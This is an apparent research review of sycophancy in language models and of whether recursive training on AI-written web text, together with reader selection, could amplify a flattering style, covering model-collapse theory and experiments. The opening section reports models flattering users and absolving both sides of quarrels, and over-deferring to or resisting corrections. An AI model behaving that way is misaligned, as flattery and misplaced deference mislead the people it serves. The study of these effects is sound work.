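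The released models were still sycophantic after ordinary post-training. Preference training lowered the factual sycophancy score by 5 to 6 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but all three models finished far above their base models on the social benchmark. When Tülu 3 was given each side's account of the same quarrel and asked for a one-word verdict on each, it absolved both parties in 99.7% of cases. Its base model did so in 76%, though base models tend to repeat one verdict whatever the story.

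Reducing deference can also make a model stubborn. Shapira and colleagues suggested answers to questions, half of which the models had initially got wrong, and in those cases the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. The more that instructions not to be sycophantic reduced deference to users, the more they also reduced deference to reliable sources.

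Sycophancy and willingness to accept corrections may be hard to separate because they depend on some of the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models kept most of their other abilities but became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A developer who wants an assistant to accept good corrections and reject bad ones has to test for both.

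Some existing models manage parts of this. When the user named an alternative in Yao and colleagues' conversations, Qwen2.5's assistant gave up nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Its base model gave up more of the firmest answers. No model in the study combined this pattern with a strong preference for credible sources over discredited ones and resistance to bare objections, although each behavior appeared in at least one model. Huang and Cai offer a way to find the remaining weak spots. They used the preference-training checkpoint of a large Tülu 3 model to predict which fifth of the questions the released version would be most likely to give way on, and 90% of the picks were right. Only 50% were right when they used another model trained from the same base, so a developer can't rely on tests of a related model.

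## What does model-collapse research predict about style?

Model-collapse research predicts that text will become less varied if models keep training on earlier models' output, but it gives no reason to expect more flattery. "Model collapse" is the damage caused by this repeated training, especially the loss of rare content and variety. Researchers usually measure prediction error or diversity, and none of the main studies has measured approval-seeking. Their results are still relevant to the fifth claim, that repetition strengthens the habit, because they show the effect of copying alone, before people choose which texts to publish or share.

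### A bell curve that learns from itself

Suppose someone scores every product description on the web for warmth, and the scores form a bell curve, with a few curt descriptions at one end and a few gushing ones at the other. A very simple model learns only the mean and the variance (a measure of spread) of these scores. It then writes n new descriptions, drawing their scores at random from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The next model is trained only on those n descriptions, learns a new mean and variance, and writes the next n.

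The spread shrinks because the scores in a sample are slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the model underestimates the spread. With maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation, where n is the sample size. If n is 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). That figure is an average, raised by a few runs with unusually wide curves, and a typical run ends at about 13%.

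Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the underestimate, and the expected variance then stays constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the spread still disappears. The random gains and losses in variance multiply, so one that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends up 25% below where it began. A few very wide curves keep the average up while nearly all the others narrow.

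The mean drifts at random. Each new mean equals the old one plus a sampling error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, proves that the mean is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given its history, is its current value. With n = 100, the mean typically moves by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 generations. Half of all runs end up warmer than the original text and half cooler. Each run's descriptions are also more alike by then, so one run may produce mostly warm copy and another mostly cool.

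Phrases behave in a similar way. Suppose 20% of descriptions contain "You deserve it!" and each generation copies n descriptions at random from the last. Eventually either all of them contain the phrase or none do. The phrase has a 20% chance of ending up in every description, equal to its starting share, according to Suresh and colleagues' analysis. A common phrase is therefore more likely to spread to every description than a rare one, but the expected share of "You deserve it!" stays at 20% in every generation.

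These effects are tiny at the scale of the web. If each generation learned from a million descriptions, ten generations would reduce the expected variance by 0.001% and typically move the mean by 0.3% of a standard deviation. Suresh and colleagues show that a phrase with λ uses in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. A phrase with 1,000 uses is practically certain to survive ten generations, while one with five uses may have as little as a 39% chance. Random copying errors can't make the web's tone noticeably sweeter, so a lasting change would need something that pushes every generation in the same direction.

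One such push comes from sampling at a low temperature, which makes likely words more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model had to choose between gushing and plain copy, and 60% of the face cream descriptions in its training data gushed. Then 69% of the first model's descriptions would gush, followed by 84% and 96% in the next two generations. But for pages where 60% of the text is plain, plain writing would take over just as quickly.

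### Replacing old data or adding to it

The worry about model collapse goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* after a 2023 preprint. They found that a model first loses rare content, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They attribute this to sampling error, models too simple to represent the data, and flaws in the training procedure. The last two could push output consistently in one direction, but the paper doesn't examine tone.

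To test the idea on a language model, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each model wrote a continuation for every passage in the dataset, and the next model trained on those continuations. Later generations predicted real text less well. They produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some it would almost never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have caused part of the shift toward likely text. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

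Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. New text joins the old text, and later models can train on both. They compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs. Each generation adds T data points, labelled by the previous model with random noise of variance σ². After g generations, the expected error is:

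with replacement: g × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

with accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The first formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, and the second is new. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded however many generations follow. For example, with 10 inputs, 111 data points and a noise variance of 1, the error after 20 generations is 2.0 if each generation's data replaces the earlier data and 0.16 if the data accumulates. Accumulation limits the error because the earlier data dilutes each new batch. By the tenth generation, the newest batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its noise adds a hundredth as much squared error as it would alone.

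The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Every generation reuses the same input values and adds the same number of points, at least d + 2. Ott obtains a similar bound when each generation has fresh inputs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on unseen stories rose over the generations when model-written stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. In a model that generates images of faces, error rose slowly even when generated images were added to the earlier ones. The faces still differed in broad features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses. Writing could change in the same way, keeping its most common styles but losing less common ones such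 as dry humour.

For style, the crucial assumption is that the noise averages to zero. Suppose instead that every model writes slightly more warmly than its training text, by an amount b. With replacement, warmth rises by b in every round of copying, or 19b after 19 rounds. With accumulation, the increases are b/2, b/3, b/4 and so on, which add up to about 2.6b over the same 19 rounds. This total grows much more slowly but has no upper limit, so accumulation alone doesn't guarantee a stable tone.

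A steady supply of human writing restores a limit on warmth. If people write a constant share h of each new batch and their style doesn't change, the average warmth levels off at b(1 − h)/h above the human level. This gap is b if people write half of the new text, and 9b if they write a tenth. The size of b matters as much as the human share, but nobody has measured it for approval-seeking. It could come from the post-training of the assistants that write web copy, or from people's choices about which outputs to publish.

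### Which kinds of collapse apply to web pretraining?

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. They then considered which kinds of collapse are likely when developers pretrain on growing datasets, filter them better each time, and keep old data as AI text accumulates. Two of them had also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral.

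| Meaning of "collapse" | Do Schaeffer and colleagues expect it? |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | No |
| Error on real data rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Error grows without limit | No |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | Not on any practical timescale |
| Extra data improves models at a different rate | Possibly |
| Whole kinds of content vanish or blend together | Yes, to an unknown extent |
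| Rare content vanishes | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| Models produce content unlike any real data | No separate forecast |

These forecasts are judgements, and other researchers are more pessimistic. According to Ott's review of the literature, Dohmatob and colleagues proved for a simplified setting that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That result concerns accuracy, and a model could stop becoming more accurate without changing its style.

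Different definitions of collapse can also describe different effects within a single proof. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the original bell curve and its copies grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, while the loss of variety adds only a limited amount to the distance. Ott shows that the mean still settles somewhere in practically every run, and that the expected distance keeps growing because the mean drifts extremely far in a few runs.

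The loss of rare content matters most for style. If blunt product reviews are rare, later models may become worse at writing them, and a larger share of their reviews will be praise, even if no single review becomes more flattering. In software manuals, where flattery is rare, the same process would remove flattery instead.

### Twenty generations of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the concern about engagement content. The researchers used two collections of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs. They started with a pool of 8,000 human texts. In each of 20 generations, they picked one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned a fresh copy on 4,000 texts from the pool. They then added 4,000 texts to the pool, combining the new model's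 output with new human texts, and varied the synthetic share of each new batch.

On a large collection of tweets, diversity and quality, as judged by a larger language model, barely changed when one sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. Both fell when the share was one eighth, fell further at one quarter, and levelled off from one half upwards. AI's estimated share of new English web pages is already above a quarter, but filtering changes how much of it reaches a training set.

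The same share of synthetic text had different effects on different datasets. One Reddit collection lost quality and diversity, but the other Reddit collection and a set of tweets by US senators lost little of either. On Wikipedia, the largest losses came at intermediate shares. The researchers suspect that the models' own biases interact with the human text, and they explored this in a small follow-up experiment.

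To find out what makes text vulnerable, Kovač and colleagues split four of the collections into 200 clusters each and ran every cluster with synthetic shares of one eighth and one quarter, for a total of 1,600 runs. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary deteriorated more, while those with more varied meanings or better human writing generally deteriorated less. Human text with a more positive tone lost slightly less quality when the researchers pooled all the data, but the separate analyses showed no clear pattern. The researchers don't report whether the models' own text became more positive over the generations, though they could easily have tested the claim about cheerfulness by running the same sentiment tool on that text.

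They did track one trait that can shift in either direction, the political lean of the senators' tweets. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced extreme ones from both sides. When the human tweets leaned strongly left or right, the models' tweets became more moderate. When they leaned moderately left, the models' tweets moved further left, and when they leaned moderately right, the models' tweets ended up on the left. A drift toward a single point somewhat left of centre would explain all of these results.

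Random sampling error can't create a resting point. But each generation in this experiment began with a fresh base model, and those models' existing biases may have pulled every chain towards the same result. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a theoretical case in which generations that learn from generated data settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of deteriorating. Nobody seems to have looked for a resting point in tone, but if there is one, repeated training could make plain pages warmer and gushing pages calmer.

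### Would a change in reviews reach an assistant's replies?

Kovač and colleagues also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, then asked each model to write all three. They tested whether six properties of the human text from each source predicted losses of quality or diversity in each kind of output. Of the 21 statistically significant links, 18 were within one source, such as between human tweets and generated tweets.

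Three significant links between sources are no more than chance would produce. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3.6 of the 72 possible links between sources should look significant even if none is real. Within a source, 18 of the 36 possible links were significant. With only 200 runs, small effects between sources could still have gone unnoticed.

If this holds for tone, AI-written reviews will mainly change how later models write reviews. A user would notice the change when asking an assistant for a product description, but might not when asking whether a rich cream replaces sunscreen. A drift in forum answers and advice columns would be more worrying, because they resemble an assistant's replies more than sales pages do.

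This separation may not be reliable. Kovač and colleagues told the models which kind of text to write, whereas a user's question often doesn't belong to one kind of web page. They also tested whether properties of the human text predicted losses elsewhere, but didn't test whether adding gushing AI reviews to one source changes the tone of another. The shifts that Xing and colleagues found in personality tests suggest that tweets can affect other behaviour, at least when the further pretraining consists only of tweets.

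Kovač and colleagues also used only small models and supervised fine-tuning. They did no preference training, which could remove a drift in tone or add a much larger one.

### Models that learn from each other

Most of these experiments use a single chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. A web crawl mixes text from many developers' models, so a stylistic habit could also spread from one developer's models to another's.

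The proofs about this cover only simplified models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) analyses several linear regression models that learn from their own private data, shared public data and each other's output. Under certain conditions on the data, the models' errors settle at a fixed level if every model keeps using some of the original data. Learning from each other's output can give the models information missing from their own data, but it also makes them more alike.

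Suppose three developers' own data would give their models warmth scores of 1, 2 and 6, and each model learns half from its own data and half from an equal mix of all three models' output. The scores settle at 2, 2.5 and 4.5. The two cooler models become warmer and the warmest becomes cooler, while the average stays at 3. Exchanging text can spread one company's flattering manner to its competitors without increasing the total amount of flattery.

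Vu and colleagues also tested real language models, fine-tuning three copies of OPT-350m, each on its own set of science or mathematics questions, and then having them learn from each other's answers for 15 generations. When half of the new training data was synthetic, the three models performed about equally well on each task. In one case, a model's error on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model first trained on that subject. The researchers measured only this error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also came to share a tone.

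In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) simulates the spread of synthetic text as an epidemic in which datasets and models infect each other, much as people and mosquitoes pass on malaria. The contamination persists if the reproduction number is above 1, and it is 1.1, 2.6 and 6.6 in Wang's three scenarios. Wang calls these figures illustrative because they depend on rough guesses about how often developers retrain models and remove AI text. Wang counts a dataset or model as infected when it has enough synthetic text to lower quality, so the simulation makes no prediction about flattery.

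Wang's experiments with GPT-2 are more informative. Each chain started with real Wikipedia text and continued for seven more generations. In those generations, a fixed share of the training text was synthetic and the rest was new real text. The table gives perplexity on unseen real text, where lower is better.

| Synthetic share of training text | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
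| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

Even a quarter of real text prevented most of the damage. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a steady supply of human writing limits the drift. However, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not the tone of what it writes.

Wang then tested whether it helps to draw the synthetic text from several models. When all the training text was synthetic, text from one model raised perplexity by 87.6 points compared with training on real text, while the same amount from five models raised it by 85.6. When half was synthetic, the increases were 2.20 and 2.18, so using several models made practically no difference.

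All the sources were versions of GPT-2, which probably made similar mistakes. Assistants from different companies may differ more, and mixing their text would cancel out some of their individual quirks but not the habits they share. If most assistants already write more warmly than people do, a crawl that mixes their text will also be warmer, and a model trained on it will start from that higher level of warmth.

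## Can readers' preferences amplify a style over model generations?

In theory, readers' preferences can amplify a style over model generations. If each new model learns only from the outputs that people liked best, a style with a small advantage eventually replaces all the others. A steady supply of human writing can stop this before the style takes over, and the web keeps far more unpopular text than the theory assumes. No study seems to have followed a flattering style through several generations of real posts and models.

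### Selection that acts like preference training

A curated loop is repeated training on model outputs that people have selected. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training other models, contains only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues use this example to introduce their theory of such loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). A shop owner who generates four product descriptions and publishes her favourite makes the same kind of selection with text.

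In the theory, a model offers K outputs and a person keeps one. Each output x has a reward r(x), which represents how much people like it. The chance that the person keeps x is:

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

The next model is a perfect copy of the text people kept. Its probability of writing x is therefore:

new p(x) = old p(x) × average of [K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)]

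The average is over the rivals that x might face. If K is very large, the rivals are always a fair sample of the model's output, and the rule becomes simpler:

new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under the old model)

An output becomes more common if its e^r is above average and rarer if it is below.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each generation by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by its maximum. The average therefore rises as long as people find some outputs more appealing than others. In the long run it reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes, so people like every remaining output equally well. That maximum is set by the most appealing output the first model could produce, because selection can't add new styles. If two styles are equally appealing and no other style is more so, both survive in their original ratio.

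Preference training has a similar effect, though developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With many candidates to choose from, t generations of the curated loop have the same result as preference training with a penalty weight of 1/t. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with each generation, and the model moves further toward the text people prefer. A model can learn to write what shop owners like even if the shop owner only wanted a good description and a later developer only wanted web text.

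Selection can also amplify traits that nobody selected for. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 new pictures each time. They favoured pictures that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. Some of the ten kinds of object became much more common than others, presumably because the classifier found them easier to recognise. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the mix stayed roughly even, though the classifier's confidence still rose for a while. Similarly, people who prefer clear product pages could make flattery more common if clear pages also flatter more.

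### A flattering style that starts at 20%

Suppose 20% of a model's product descriptions flatter the reader, and shop owners are twice as likely to keep a flattering draft as a plain one. In the formula, e^r is 2 for flattering drafts and 1 for plain ones. With many drafts to choose from, the flattering share after one generation is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If models train only on curated AI text, the odds of a flattering description double each generation, and the share goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. If owners choose between only two drafts, the share grows more slowly, from 20% to 25%, 32%, 39% and 47%.

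Now suppose three-quarters of each training corpus is human text, in which the flattering share stays at 20%. With many drafts again, the rule is:

new p = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 2p/(1 + p) = 0.15 + 0.5p/(1 + p)

The share rises to 23% after one generation and settles at 25%, where the formula gives 0.15 + 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the starting share or the advantage. The result depends heavily on how much human text the corpus contains:

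| Human share of each corpus | Flattering share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 97% | 20.4% |

AI-written pages make up about 24% of a recent crawl, so it is close to the 75% row. A pool of crawls going back to 2013 would be closer to the 97% row, where selection has almost no effect.

A style that hardly exists in human writing needs a much larger advantage to spread. If a quarter of the corpus is AI text, people have to keep that style more than four times as often as the alternatives. Otherwise, each generation's human text dilutes it faster than selection multiplies it.

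Ferbach and colleagues also prove a general limit on how far a model can move from human text, but it applies only when there is little curated text or selection is weak. When a quarter of the corpus is curated AI text, the limit covers choices between two or three candidates. The example still settles with more candidates because flattery's advantage is only two to one.

### When readers' tastes change too

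The example assumes that people's tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its setup, people keep the outputs that match their current taste, and the next model trains on those. Their taste then moves a little towards the average of the new model's outputs.

If models train only on curated AI text, any one kind of output can take over completely, with people's taste shifting to match it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their proof applies only when the winner already makes up more than three-quarters of the output and readers' taste is already close to it, so it doesn't show that a style with a small lead must win. If each round instead includes enough outside data, the system settles on the same mix whatever its starting point.

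In one experiment, GPT-2 wrote news texts on four topics, and a program simulated readers who preferred sport. Each round, the program kept 2,500 of 5,000 texts for the next round of training. By the tenth round, more than 90% of the texts were about sport. When the simulated readers preferred science and technology, that topic came to dominate instead. Adding real news to the training text made the output more balanced.

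Most of this effect came from readers' original taste rather than changes in it. Their taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or about a tenth of the way over the whole experiment. In a similar test with pictures, faster-changing tastes slowed the takeover because they first moved towards output that was still varied. Selection was also very strong. The formula gave a text that fully matched readers' taste about 148 times the weight of an unrelated one, compared with twice the weight in the product-description example.

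Changing tastes would not necessarily make flattery more popular. If 80% of descriptions are plain at first, familiarity pulls readers towards plain writing. Flattery would have to become common through some other advantage before familiarity could draw readers to it.

It is also unclear how much outside data is enough. If matching text has twice the weight of unrelated text, the proof guarantees a single outcome only when about 99% of the data comes from outside. In the image experiments, 90% was enough even with much stronger selection, so the guarantee is very conservative.

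The choice of outside data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues designed a set of real pictures to keep four kinds of object from disappearing. Each kind still made up more than 8% of the output when two-thirds of the training data was generated. An even mix of real pictures did not keep all four above 8% even when only half of the training data was generated. A developer worried about flattery could similarly add more plain and critical writing.

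### Developers' filters and competing models

Developers select text too, and they may not share readers' tastes. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which a developer filters a model's outputs before the public chooses among them. If the developer and the public like the same things, variety disappears fastest. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If they have no favourites in common, the developer decides what survives and the public can choose only from that. This suggests that a developer who dislikes flattery could overrule readers who enjoy it.

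That conclusion seems to depend on assuming that each new model reproduces only the developer's selection. If the next model instead trains on text that passes both selections, the simple rule for many candidates multiplies the two preferences, and their order doesn't matter. Suppose readers keep flattering text twice as often as plain text. Flattering text will become less common if the developer keeps plain text three times as often as flattering text. With a weaker preference of 1.5 times, flattering text will still spread, but more slowly than it would without the developer's filter.

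Falahati and colleagues also assume that human text eventually becomes a negligible share of the data. Their GPT-2 experiment tested preferences for sentence length, not tone. The quality filters that developers are known to use score text mostly on form and topic, so they may not select for or against flattery.

Other companies' models also affect this loop. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train on real data and on each other's outputs, some of which people have selected. Both models stabilise if the share of real data is large enough. But giving one model more human-selected text can make its outputs less appealing to its own users in the long run. The selected text changes that model's outputs, which the second model trains on, and the second model's outputs return to the first model's training data. Depending on how the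 models interact, this feedback can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of the original selection.

### Does the web select text this way?

Most text that nobody selects stays on the web, although in the theory it disappears. A crawler can copy a post with no likes as easily as one with thousands, and a product page that sells nothing may remain online for years.

Many publishers also post whatever the model generates. The owner of a site with 26,000 articles about eggs is unlikely to compare four drafts of each. If publishers applied the two-to-one selection to only a fifth of AI text and posted the rest as generated, the flattering share would be 32% instead of 80% after four generations of training on AI text alone. If three-quarters of the training text were human-written, the share would settle at 21% instead of 25%.

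People who care more about a text may rewrite it instead of choosing among drafts. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked participants in a writing study how they would approach similar tasks in future. Many wanted to edit an AI draft, others preferred to write alone, and only three would use the AI text unchanged. These are stated intentions, and people running a content site may behave differently. Editing can remove flattery as easily as add it, so it doesn't necessarily push the style in one direction.

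Readers can still influence training data after a page is published. People link to pages they like, and Common Crawl gives priority to well-linked sites. DCLM's quality classifier was trained partly on highly rated Reddit explanations, so Reddit votes can affect which pages a developer keeps. The effect on flattery depends on whether the people who link and vote reward it.

### What people choose when they vote

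On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, according to the site's *Sentiment Control*. A 64% win rate means odds of about 1.8 to 1, close to the two-to-one advantage in the example. But these comparisons are observational, so the more positive answers may also have been better in other ways. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

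Arena's voters judge replies addressed to them, so any praise in a reply is for them. Someone who reads a forum reply praising a stranger may find it insincere. The 1.8-to-1 advantage may therefore be smaller on the web, or disappear.

Votes on Reddit are closer to the web case, because most voters are reading replies to someone else. La Cava and colleagues used a classifier to measure social signals in comments, and found that AI-written comments expressed more admiration and appreciation than human ones in all five types of community studied. AI comments also expressed more emotional support in three of the five, but less in debate forums. This is some evidence that AI replies are more approval-seeking than human ones. But most comparisons of votes found no reliable difference between AI and human comments. The researchers didn't test whether more admiring comments got more votes, so even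 where AI comments did better, admiration may not have been the reason.

Community Notes, a system on X that lets users add context to misleading posts, provides a field test of readers' preferences. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer that researched and posted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, even though X labelled them as AI-written. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

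The raters' tags suggest that they valued the AI notes for neutral language and better sources. The system also rewards neutrality, because a note scores well only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This kind of selection would favour plain writing over flattery. Other selection rules could favour angry writing, as El and Zou's simulated elections suggest.

X nevertheless publicly displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, compared with 18% of human notes). AI writers got access to posts only after enough users had flagged them, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score in X's system. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Timing, as well as readers' preferences, can therefore affect which text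 a platform displays.

These studies measure one round of selection. They don't show that the winning text entered a training set, or that a later model wrote more like it.

### When people start to write like AI

Human text limits the loop only if its own style stays the same. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the originals. The 20 words that the model overused most in each language became an average of 15.1% more common in news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Comparison words, which the model and people used at the same rate, became 4.5% less common.

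Use of the AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages, including by 25.5% in English, and fell in eight. Words meaning "emphasise" were AI-favoured in 24 languages, and words such as "innovative" and "groundbreaking" in 18. Such words can make a text sound more promotional, but they don't flatter the reader.

Juzek suggests that people pick up these words because repeated exposure makes them feel familiar and acceptable. But some of the news articles may be AI-written or AI-edited, which would raise the counts without any change in how people write unaided. The mix of news sources also varied from year to year. Unscripted speech is better evidence because it isn't copied from a chatbot, and Juzek cites studies that found a shift towards AI-favoured words there too.

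Using different assistants might not prevent this convergence. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, models from different companies changed students' drafts in similar ways. But people may avoid a style once they associate it with AI. Juzek cites research suggesting that the best-known AI words may have become less common after drawing public attention, while less conspicuous ones kept rising.

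Both reactions would change the outcome of the product-description example. Suppose that in each generation, human writers close a tenth of the gap between the share of their own descriptions that are flattering and the share in the whole corpus. The corpus share would reach about 29% after ten generations and keep rising toward 100%. If people instead avoided flattery because it sounded like AI, and the human share fell to 15%, the corpus share would settle at 19%, slightly below where it started, even though shop owners would still prefer flattering drafts by two to one.
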